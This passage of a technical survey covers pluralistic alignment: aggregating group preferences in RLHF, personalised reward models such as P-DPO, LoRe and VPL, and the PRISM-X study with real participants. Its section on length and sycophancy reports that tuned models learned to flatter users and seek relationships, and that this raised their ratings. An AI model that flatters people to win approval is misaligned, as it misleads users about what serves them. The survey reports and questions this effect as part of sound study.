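There are also rules between the two extremes. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a formula from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*:

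$$\frac{1}{a}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a r_i}\right).$$

This approaches the average of the $N$ rewards as $a$ approaches zero, and the lowest reward as $a$ becomes more negative. In the 80–20 example, with each person counted once, the warm reply still wins at $a = -0.1$, by 3.06 to 3.00. At $a = -0.2$, its score drops to 2.90 and the blended reply wins.

Another option is to combine reward models by voting. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds a jury of reward models, each representing one rater, which rank several candidate outputs. In tests with simulated raters, both the jury's membership and the voting rule could change the winner. But a jury with the same 80–20 split would still elect the warm reply under all four rules Freedman compares, including Borda count and instant runoff, so the minority would need more than its proportional share of seats to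 change the result.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the max–min rule to language models in 2024. Their objective, for group reward models $r_g$, is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the last term is the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

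In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the labels favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test didn't require a difficult compromise.

In the larger test, GPT-4 compared replies from tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 with replies from the original. For one pair of simulated groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons for the two groups. Pooled training with a 10:1 majority won 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. But MaxMin-RLHF used evenly divided raters, so the fairer baseline is pooled training on evenly divided raters, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. Across three such pairs, MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-served group's win rate by between 1 and 6 percentage points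 over that baseline. Because the test used only 50 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues brought the same idea to DPO. Their method minimises the largest loss of any group, where $\mathcal{D}_g$ stands for group $g$'s labels:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g).$$

Training assigns each group a weight. The weight grows as the group's losses accumulate, which gives the group's labels more influence on the policy. A correction for group size keeps small groups from losing influence merely because they have fewer labels.

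Since the prompt includes the group, this policy can give the majority a warm reply and the minority a brisk one, whereas MaxMin-RLHF has to find a compromise. Here, the weights instead protect groups whose preferences the model is slow to learn.

The main test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B with a version of their method based on IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. Compared with ordinary IPO, it improved both loss and accuracy for the country with the worst results and narrowed the gaps between countries. They report little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. They acknowledge that the worst-group objective may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance worst-group and average performance.

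A group's loss may be high because its members disagree with each other, even if the policy doesn't serve the group badly. If they split evenly on every pair, their DPO loss can't fall below 0.69, however good the policy is. The untuned reference policy already has a loss of 0.69 for every group, so training can't improve a strict worst-group objective when the data includes such a group. The survey experiment avoided this problem by treating each country's most popular answer as preferred to the others. It therefore treated a country where 40% chose that answer the same as one where everyone did.

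Chance errors are larger for groups with few labels. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate for each of ten groups, and the developer measures this with 100 labels per group. The lowest of the ten measurements will be about 63% on average, and a developer who then concentrates on that group is responding to noise. Measuring again on new labels would reveal the mistake, but an error in a small group's reward model persists throughout tuning.

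### Later comparisons of average and max–min

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared the two rules with an adaptive rule on three language models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict or rank the answers to opinion surveys without being told which group had given them. A federated version of GPO's module supplied each group's rewards.

The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far. A group whose running average reward is 0.70 gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.80. Every group keeps some weight, and when the groups' rewards are nearly equal, training is close to using a plain average.

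On the survey of countries, the adaptive rule produced the highest average score and the highest worst-group score for all three models. Training on the minimum produced a lower average and, surprisingly, a lower worst-group score. Srewa and colleagues suggest that learning can stall when each update depends on only one group. On the US survey, the adaptive rule did not always score highest. For the smallest model, training on the minimum gave an average score of 0.823 on the prediction task, against 0.780 for the adaptive rule. For the 3-billion-parameter model on the ranking task, training on the minimum gave a slightly higher worst-group score, 0.294 against 0.285, but a much lower average, 0.434 against 0.499.

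These results count against taking the minimum, but they don't directly test MaxMin-RLHF. The 2025 paper's formula takes the minimum separately for each question, so a different group can determine the reward each time. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over many prompts before taking the minimum. The "average" rule in these experiments also differs from the one in the 80–20 example, because it gives each group equal weight regardless of size. With equal weights, the blended reply would win in that example by 3 points to 2.

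The scores also measure agreement with the module's predictions of group opinion, which supplied the training rewards. If the module is wrong about a small group, a policy can score well while misrepresenting that group.

### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO; Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) requires a reward model to predict different groups' choices about equally well. The paper defines three versions of this condition, all of which use the probability that the model assigns to the output a rater chose.

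- **Demographic parity:** the average probability is about the same for every group.
- **Equalized odds:** the averages match separately among pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** the averages match among people who share some other attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in an educational chatbot.

Each trained model satisfies one fairness condition, such as demographic parity, within a tolerance. Demographic parity requires $|q_1 - q_g| \le \gamma_g$ for every other group $g$, where $q_g$ is the average probability for group $g$ and $\gamma_g$ is the tolerance. Because every group is compared only with group 1, nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36. Two groups that are each within 0.02 of group 1 can't be more than 0.04 apart.

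To enforce the condition, training adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\min_\phi\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \lambda^\top C(\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $C$ measures how far each condition is from being met. The algorithm trains the reward model with the penalty weights $\lambda$ fixed, increases the weights for violated conditions, and repeats. The guarantee is only as good as the data from the smallest group. Its error term shrinks with the square root of that group's size, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

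Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that can reveal social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table compares the original language models with reward models trained under demographic parity.

| Model | Bias on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on clear questions |
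|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 → 6.8 | 63.9% → 63.2% | 83.2% → 83.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 → 9.2 | 42.1% → 46.6% | 71.9% → 72.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 → 9.1 | 59.0% → 59.2% | 74.1% → 75.1% |

Across all three conditions, accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 percentage points, so any loss on this benchmark was small. But the baseline was the language model before any reward training, so some of the reduction in bias may come from training on PRISM and not from the fairness condition. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a reward model trained on the same data without the penalty. Choi and colleagues made that kind of comparison on US census data about employment, where demographic parity cut the gap between groups from 3.7 to 0.7 points with no measurable loss of accuracy.

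The loss of accuracy could be much larger when groups want opposite things. In the 80–20 example, the majority prefers the warm reply to the brisk one and the minority prefers the reverse. A reward model that isn't given the rater's group can assign both groups' choices the same probability only by scoring the two replies equally. If it treated every such pair this way, its accuracy would fall from about 80% to 50%. A model that is given the group can equalize the probabilities without this loss.

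PRISM's raters chose their own topics, so one group may also have compared responses that were closer in quality than those another group compared. Even an ideal reward model would then be less confident about the first group's choices. The penalty would apply to this gap in confidence as if it were unfairness, and the model could reduce the penalty by becoming less confident about the other groups' choices.

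### Unknown or private groups

MaxMin-RLHF needs group labels only during training, so its policy works for users who don't disclose their group. The same is true of FARO when its reward model doesn't take the group as an input. A policy that takes the group in its prompt needs another source for it when the user doesn't provide it.

Choi and colleagues describe a version of FARO in which a language model infers attributes from the prompt. Wrong guesses reduce the already modest benefit of knowing the group. In the 60–40 example, an inferred label that is right 70% of the time lowers accuracy from 60% to 54%. Inferring attributes also overrides the choice of users who preferred not to disclose them.

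Both papers by Srewa and colleagues use federated training, which protects the raters' data. Each group keeps its labels on its own system and sends the central server only its rewards for the policy's outputs. The server has no access to individual raters' answers, but the rewards reveal how much each group likes each output. Members also have to trust whoever runs their group's system, and it isn't obvious who that should be when the group is a country or a religion.

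## Training with information about individual raters

Researchers can rarely tell from a rater's group which reply that person will choose, so they have also trained models on what each person chose or wrote. The invented record for rater 0417 contained 45 earlier ratings and a short statement of what they want from an AI. A developer can use such a record to learn a vector for the rater, estimate how much they value a few shared qualities, infer a vector from their past choices, or give the model a written description of them.

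Methods of all four kinds have done well in tests on simulated raters or benchmarks. In *PRISM-X*, a large experiment with real people, tuning on each person's own choices gained only 1.46 points out of 100 over tuning on everyone's choices together.

### An embedding for each rater

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, extended DPO to use rater identifiers. Their method, personalised DPO or P-DPO, has four steps:

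1. Look up the rater's identifier in a table of user embeddings.
2. Place the embedding before the prompt, where it takes up the space of about ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.
3. Compute how likely the policy is to write each of the two outputs after that embedding and prompt.
4. Adjust the policy and the embedding together, so that the rater's chosen output becomes more likely.

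In the basic version, each embedding is the sum of a part that all raters share and a personal offset. If the rater has also written a description of themselves, it goes into the input as ordinary text.

The loss uses each label twice. For a user $u$, let

$$m_\theta(u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)},$$

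which is the gap in implied scores from ordinary DPO, except that the policy now also receives the user. The loss for a label from rater $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \sigma\big(m_\theta(u_i)\big) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(m_\theta(u_0)\big).$$

The first term trains the policy on the label with rater $i$'s embedding. The second trains it on the same label with the embedding of a generic user, $u_0$, who represents all users. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight each term gets, and Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their simulated tests.

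Suppose three raters choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker and one chooses the brisk reply. The policy can learn to write warm replies when given any of the first three raters' embeddings and brisk ones when given the fourth's. It also learns from all four labels how to reply to a generic user, which it uses for people without their own embedding, so they get warm replies, as they would under ordinary DPO.

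In one test, Li and colleagues took ten raters from OpenAI's summarisation data and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The tuned policy wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as correct because they are the shortest possible. The embeddings clearly separated the two types of rater, but the training examples contained no empty summaries. The policy had extrapolated far beyond them, to an output that few people who choose the shorter of two summaries would want.

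A later experiment trained the models on PRISM, and GPT-4o judged their replies while role-playing each participant. P-DPO matched or beat ordinary DPO on 62–66% of 76 replies, even though both models received the participants' written information. With only 76 replies, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Ties also counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. In a larger run with 256 replies for 70 users, a version of P-DPO without the written information scored 65%.

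### Shared components with personal weights

Learning ten tokens for each rater in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters means learning about 41,000 numbers from one person's choices, which is a lot. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each rater with a few numbers.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, trains a reward model that gives every output several component scores. Each rater has a weight for each component, and their reward for an output is the weighted sum:

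$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot R(x,y),$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the list of component scores and $w_i$ is the list of rater $i$'s weights. Training learns the components and the weights together with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose there are two components. Output X scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, while output Y scores 0 and 1.5.

| Rater | Weights | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Chance of choosing X |
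|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 85% |
| Second rater | 0.2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Averaged weights | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 57% |

The averaged weights slightly favour X. This greatly understates the first rater's preference for X and is wrong for the second rater. Training on their pooled choices would do no better, because the two raters together chose X 55% of the time.

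In LoRe itself, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Scaling the weights in the example to meet that rule changes the two raters' chances of choosing X to 80% and 29%. Because weights can't be negative, a higher score on a component can't lower any rater's reward for a reply. If some raters want long replies and others want short ones, the model needs a separate component for each preference. Freedman allowed negative weights when using LoRe to build juries of reward models, so that one component could represent opposite preferences.

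To add a new rater, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that rater's weights. The table compares how accurately LoRe and one pooled Bradley–Terry model predicted new raters' choices.

| New raters | Labels from each new rater | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summarisation raters, 100 labels per training rater | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
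| Summarisation raters, 150 labels per training rater | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated raters were an easy case for LoRe because Bose and colleagues created them by taking weighted combinations of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. On the real summarisation raters, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each training rater supplied 150 labels instead of 100, because the pooled model gained more from the extra data.

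The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. Suppose raters belong to two equal groups and choose the kind of reply their group prefers 70% of the time. A model that used three choices to assign each new rater to a group would be right for 78% of them and would predict 61% of later choices, against 50% by guessing. A gain of ten points from about four labels therefore requires fairly strong preferences that matter in almost every comparison. Part of the gain may instead come from components that work better than the pooled model for everybody. A test that gave all new raters the same average weights would separate the two explanations. The personal weights did contribute something, since accuracy rose as Bose and colleagues supplied more labels from each new rater.

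### Embeddings inferred from past choices

P-DPO and LoRe both need some fitting before they can adapt to a new person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a second network, the encoder, to produce the embedding directly from a few choices. The method, variational preference learning (VPL), works as follows:

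1. The encoder takes several pairs of outputs that one rater has compared, with the rater's choices.
2. It produces a mean and a variance for each number in the user embedding, which together describe a range of plausible embeddings.
3. The training program draws one embedding $z$ at random from that range.
4. The reward model scores outputs using the prompt, the output and $z$.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which a language model turns each pair into numbers. An attention layer then combines the pairs, and two simple layers calculate the mean and variance.

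For a rater $h$ with choices $D_h$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z) - r(x,y_r,z)\big)\Big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's range of embeddings and $p$ is a standard bell curve. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, weighted by $\eta$, pulls every rater's range towards the same bell curve, which discourages extreme embeddings based on only a few choices.

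If the variance is large, the developer can ask the user about the pair most likely to reduce it. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions this way greatly reduced how many a user had to answer.

Poddar and colleagues' reward model may produce much larger rewards for one user than for another, and the larger rewards could then dominate the tuning of a shared policy. They avoid this by converting rewards into bounded scores based on pairwise comparisons.

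Variational preference learning (VPL) reportedly improved reward prediction by 10–25% over earlier methods on language data with conflicting preferences. Bose and colleagues got much weaker results from VPL on the PRISM dataset. Its accuracy was 64.6% for raters in the training data but 58.2% for new raters, below the pooled model's 61.0%. Additional choices from a new rater hardly changed VPL's embedding of that rater.

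### When the model ignores the embedding

One possible explanation for such results is that the reward model does not use the embedding. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often gives every rater nearly the same embedding, a problem known as posterior collapse.

Early in training, the embeddings are noisy and the text of the two outputs is much more informative, so the reward model can reduce its loss considerably from the text alone. The encoder can then reduce the loss further by giving every rater the standard bell curve. This makes the second term of the objective zero, but it leaves an ordinary reward model that doesn't use the embeddings.

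Kim and Kim detect collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected outputs in all of a rater's pairs and running the encoder again, which simulates a rater with the opposite preferences. If the embedding contains the rater's preferences, its mean should reverse sign while its variance stays the same. In a collapsed model, neither changes.

Their repair, swap-guided preference learning, builds this test into training. It adds the penalty

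$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\mathrm{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{c}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\mathrm{swap}})\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, $c$ balances the two parts, and $\cos$ is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites. The penalty is zero when the means are exact opposites and the variances match. The method also allows more complicated ranges of embeddings than a bell curve, and it increases an embedding's influence on the reward when the preference signal is strong.

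The table shows accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In these data, each simulated rater always preferred the reply that GPT-4 had scored higher on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

| Reward model | Two types of rater | Four types of rater |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types of rater, VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights that Kim and Kim tried, and the repair added about five points of accuracy. With two types, VPL did not collapse in the run shown, and about 91% of the numbers in its embedding varied between raters. Its accuracy still matched the pooled model's, so an embedding can vary between raters without improving accuracy.

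The invented opposites are unrealistic because reversing every choice also reverses preferences that everyone shares. For example, the opposite of a rater who chose correct answers over wrong ones prefers wrong answers. The encoder may therefore use part of the embedding to represent standards that don't distinguish real raters from one another.

### Written profiles

A developer can describe a rater with a written profile instead of an embedding, by putting the rater's demographics, stated wishes or summarised past choices into the prompt of a policy or reward model. Users can read and correct such a profile, unlike an embedding, which is a list of numbers.

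A user's past choices need some interpretation before they are useful as a profile. In P-GenRM, the system that groups users by written descriptions of their preferences, Zhang and colleagues train a language model to do the interpreting. Given a new request and some past choices, the model describes what the user probably wants in this situation, writes a list of weighted criteria, and scores each candidate reply against them. The criteria can therefore favour short replies when a person is driving and expressive ones when the same person is chatting casually.

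The model first learns from worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the user's chosen reply higher and for writing criteria that cover wishes the user has stated. A final stage focuses on difficult pairs of replies. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on benchmarks for personalised reward models.

### Personalized RewardBench

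*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise a reply that suits a particular user. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, one per user, on arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of points the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that covered those points and another that avoided them.

People then rated the replies from 1 to 5. The rejected replies averaged 4.3 to 4.7 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 on the user's own points. The chosen replies averaged more than 4.8 on every measure. A model that scored only general quality would therefore still do better than guessing.

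| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, without the user's profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B, without the user's profile | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, fine-tuned on the same data as VPL | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

Models with no information about the user got the two highest scores in each column. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. Gemini-3-Flash may also have benefited from judging replies it had written. The personalised methods were at a disadvantage because most of them learn from several choices per person, while the benchmark has only one question per user.

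Adding users' raw histories to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that these models were not trained on such histories and cannot identify which parts matter for the current question. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of what the user likely wants, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it. This supports P-GenRM's approach of writing criteria before scoring.

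Ma and colleagues give weak evidence for their further claim that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model will guide a policy. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the replies each one selected from 16 candidates, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.26. A random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about a third of the time. The correlation was 0.37 when they used the reward models to tune a policy.

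### PRISM-X

None of these results shows whether people prefer a model that has learned from their own choices. For *PRISM-X*, researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions went back to the people who had supplied the PRISM data in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B in the version released by Meta;
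- the same model tuned with ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM labels;
- the same model tuned with P-DPO, which used each participant's own embedding;
- a prompted model, which received either the participant's demographics or those details with a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o.

The P-DPO model built each embedding from a weighted set of shared embeddings, similar to how LoRe builds a reward from shared components. Half the participants in each prompting condition used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the other half used a 70-billion-parameter model.

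Each participant held four rounds of conversation, three on the kinds of topic used in PRISM and one on emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, participants sent one opening message to all four models and picked the best reply. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

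| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly payment compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on individual data | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled data | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with user details | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, including on emotional wellbeing. Pooled tuning alone achieved about three quarters of the gain in ratings. The remaining difference between the tuned models, 1.46 points, was statistically significant. After correction for multiple tests, the differences in payments and in how often participants ranked each model first were not significant.

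Prompting with personal information did worse than using none. The researchers describe the differences between the prompting versions as minimal, but demographics averaged 52 and summaries 59. The P-DPO model averaged 65, which implies roughly 59 for the generic model. On these figures, the summaries did not hurt performance, and most of the decline came from the demographics. The researchers caution that they had not optimised their prompts and that prompting probably works better with more capable models.

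### Length and sycophancy

The tuned models also wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Length alone would therefore multiply the tuned models' odds against the generic model by about 1.25, compared with the actual figures of 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. For the prompted model, length alone would multiply the odds by 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80.

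These estimates are rough, because longer replies may also have contained better advice. The study's own adjustment for length is consistent with them. It greatly reduced the advantage of pooled tuning and removed the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings, but individual tuning kept a significant lead over the generic model. The two tuned models wrote first replies of about the same length, so length does not explain the small difference between them.

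Tuning also changed the tone of the replies. GPT-5.4 graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other models on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (such as presenting themselves as a friend), and 0.46 higher on specificity.

Participants gave higher ratings to replies that showed more of any of the three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of sycophancy was associated with a 2.25-point higher rating. The tuned models' extra half point of sycophancy would then correspond to about 1.1 rating points, almost as much as the whole gain from individual data. Sycophancy also built up during conversations, because when a participant became more agreeable, the model's next reply tended to become more sycophantic, and vice versa.

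Both tuned models learned these traits from people's real choices. People may not be able to tell from a few minutes of conversation whether flattery will serve them well over months of use, so higher ratings are weak evidence of lasting benefit.

### Simulated participants

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked transcripts of the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations first.

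Both versions reproduced the broad order of the four models, although the one using real transcripts put pooled tuning ahead of individual tuning. They were much worse at matching individual participants' preferences. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time from real transcripts and 32.3% of the time after its own conversations, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

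The order of presentation affected the simulated participants far more than the real ones. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in only 7.2%. Real participants ranked the model in each position as the best in between 23% and 29% of trials. The simulated participants also chose blander topics, agreed with the models more, and often repeated details from their profiles.

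A developer could therefore use this kind of simulation to find that tuning beats prompting, but not to measure a difference of one or two points between tuning methods. GPT-4o is an old model, and simulators trained to imitate people may do better.

### Why large simulated gains can shrink

A simulated rater usually applies the same rule to every pair of responses. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 supplied labels for six users with opposing preferences, such as for friendly or unfriendly replies. P-DPO won 91% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. The opposing labels largely cancelled out in ordinary DPO's pooled training, while P-DPO trained each embedding on perfectly consistent preferences.

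Real people are less consistent, so knowing their preferences improves predictions much less. Much of what people want is also the same for everyone, and a model tuned on pooled data already learns it. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the pooled model could also learn some differences between people from what they asked about.

GPT-4 both supplied the labels for the six users and judged the results against the same written wishes. A policy that imitates GPT-4's idea of an unfriendly reply will do well in such a test, even though a person who dislikes friendliness might not like its replies.

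The 1.46 points might also understate what individual data can do, because PRISM has few comparisons per person and its short replies came from 2023 models. The labels could also have become stale over the two-year gap, though 92% of participants said their old statement of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. More labels per person, on replies that differ in ways people care about, could produce a larger gain, but researchers would need to test that on real people again.

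### New users and few labels

The four approaches ask different things of someone new.

| Approach | What the system keeps for each person | What it needs from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | An embedding | Nothing for generic replies; choices and further training for personal ones |
| LoRe | A few weights | A few choices, to fit the weights |
| VPL | An embedding, or the choices it came from | A few choices, with no further training |
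| Written profile | Text | A description, or choices to summarise |

PRISM-X tested P-DPO only on people whose labels were used to train the model, so it does not estimate how well personal embeddings would work for people who join later.

With few labels, even a small number of weights can fit noise. Suppose a new user chooses output X over output Y once, and LoRe divides a total weight of 1 between the two components in the earlier example. The best fit puts all the weight on the first component and predicts that the user will choose X 88% of the time. If the user had chosen X three times and Y once, the first component's weight would be 0.74 and the prediction would be 75%. Without the limit on the total, fitting to a single choice would keep increasing the weights, just as scores keep growing when every label agrees.

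Developers can reduce this risk by starting from the average rater's weights and moving far from them only after seeing several of a rater's choices. The second term in VPL's objective has a similar effect. More flexible models need stronger limits. In Bose and colleagues' tests, PAL, a method that represents each rater as a mix of several typical raters, correctly predicted 70.8% of choices for PRISM participants in its training data but only 59.0% for new participants.

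### Privacy and acceptable data

PRISM-X also asked participants about six kinds of data that an AI could use to adapt to them. They rated each from 0 to 100 for usefulness, comfort and how much control it left them. The table gives averages across the three questions.

| Data used to adapt the model | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Wishes the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of outputs | 73 |
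| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood | 50 |
| Physical reactions, recorded by a camera | 36 |

People were most willing to share what they had deliberately told the system. Chat history scored 71 for usefulness but 58 for control. Demographics were less acceptable than ratings and seem to have produced the worst replies. Based on this experiment, developers have little reason to collect them for personalisation.

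Ratings reveal a good deal about a person. Someone's choices between political replies may expose their politics even if they never state them, and an embedding learned from those choices can retain that information in a form the person can't inspect. Deleting the embedding would not remove all of this information, because the same labels were also used to train the shared policy or components.

Borrowing from similar users, as P-GenRM does, creates another risk, because those people's histories have to stay available for requests that aren't theirs.

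*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated training and infers a separate range of embeddings for each client from that client's own comparisons. Anything a client sends, such as an embedding or an update to the shared model, could still reveal information about the choices behind it. LoRe keeps only a few weights for each person, which limits how much a personal record can contain, but these may be enough to show which side of a dispute someone takes.

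## Rater groups and user information in image generators

Raters disagree about images as well as text. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images. Each image received about 32 ratings on a five-point scale, and on average only about half of them fell on the most common score. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.24.

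Agreement was low partly because the researchers favoured images that had already split opinion. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image. Images that nearly all of these raters had called unsafe made up half of the original collection but only about a tenth of the 1,000 selected.

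### Recruiting across combined groups

The resulting dataset, DIVE, has raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories, with 23 to 25 people recruited for each group. An ordinary sample might include many women and many people under 28 but very few young South Asian women. Each person judged about 50 images, and the members of each group together judged an average of 936 of the 1,000 images.

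Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "unsure", name the type of harm and explain their rating. The table shows how often a rater from the first group would give a higher score than one from the second, where 50% means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
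| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are statistically significant but small, so group identity only weakly predicts one person's rating, as it did for text. Groups also differed less when predicting what others would object to than when reporting their own reactions.

Rastogi and colleagues then divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with all other raters. Black raters aged 18–27 had the highest ratio, 1.38, with agreement of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with other raters, but even they were far from unanimous. Of 31 groups defined by two attributes, only this one and Black raters aged 28–43 had a statistically significant ratio after correction for multiple tests. Rastogi and colleagues also conclude that groups defined by all three attributes are more cohesive than broad ones, but they report ratios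 only for groups defined by at most two.

Group differences could still change which images a safety review flags. One simulation compared reviews that averaged five ratings from a single group with reviews that averaged five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black rater groups each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category (5–6%) that the other raters would have passed. White raters passed 17 that the others would have flagged.

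### What DIVE can't separate

The policy-trained raters and two automated safety classifiers missed many of the biased images that DIVE's raters considered harmful. The researchers did not record the policy raters' demographics, so they can't tell whether training or background explains the difference. They also can't separate reactions to the prompt from reactions to the picture, because raters judged the two together.

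DIVE is also limited because it contains harm ratings instead of preference labels. Some of the group differences may therefore reflect general strictness, which cancels out when a rater compares images. But strictness doesn't explain all of the differences, since Black raters also ranked the images somewhat differently from most other groups. DIVE has no repeat ratings either, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement would remain if the same people rated the images again.

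Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether a small Gemma model could judge images as a member of each group would. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.024 without demographic information to about 0.23 with it. But only the prompts with demographics explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. That explanation alone could account for much of the improvement.

### Learning one community's standards

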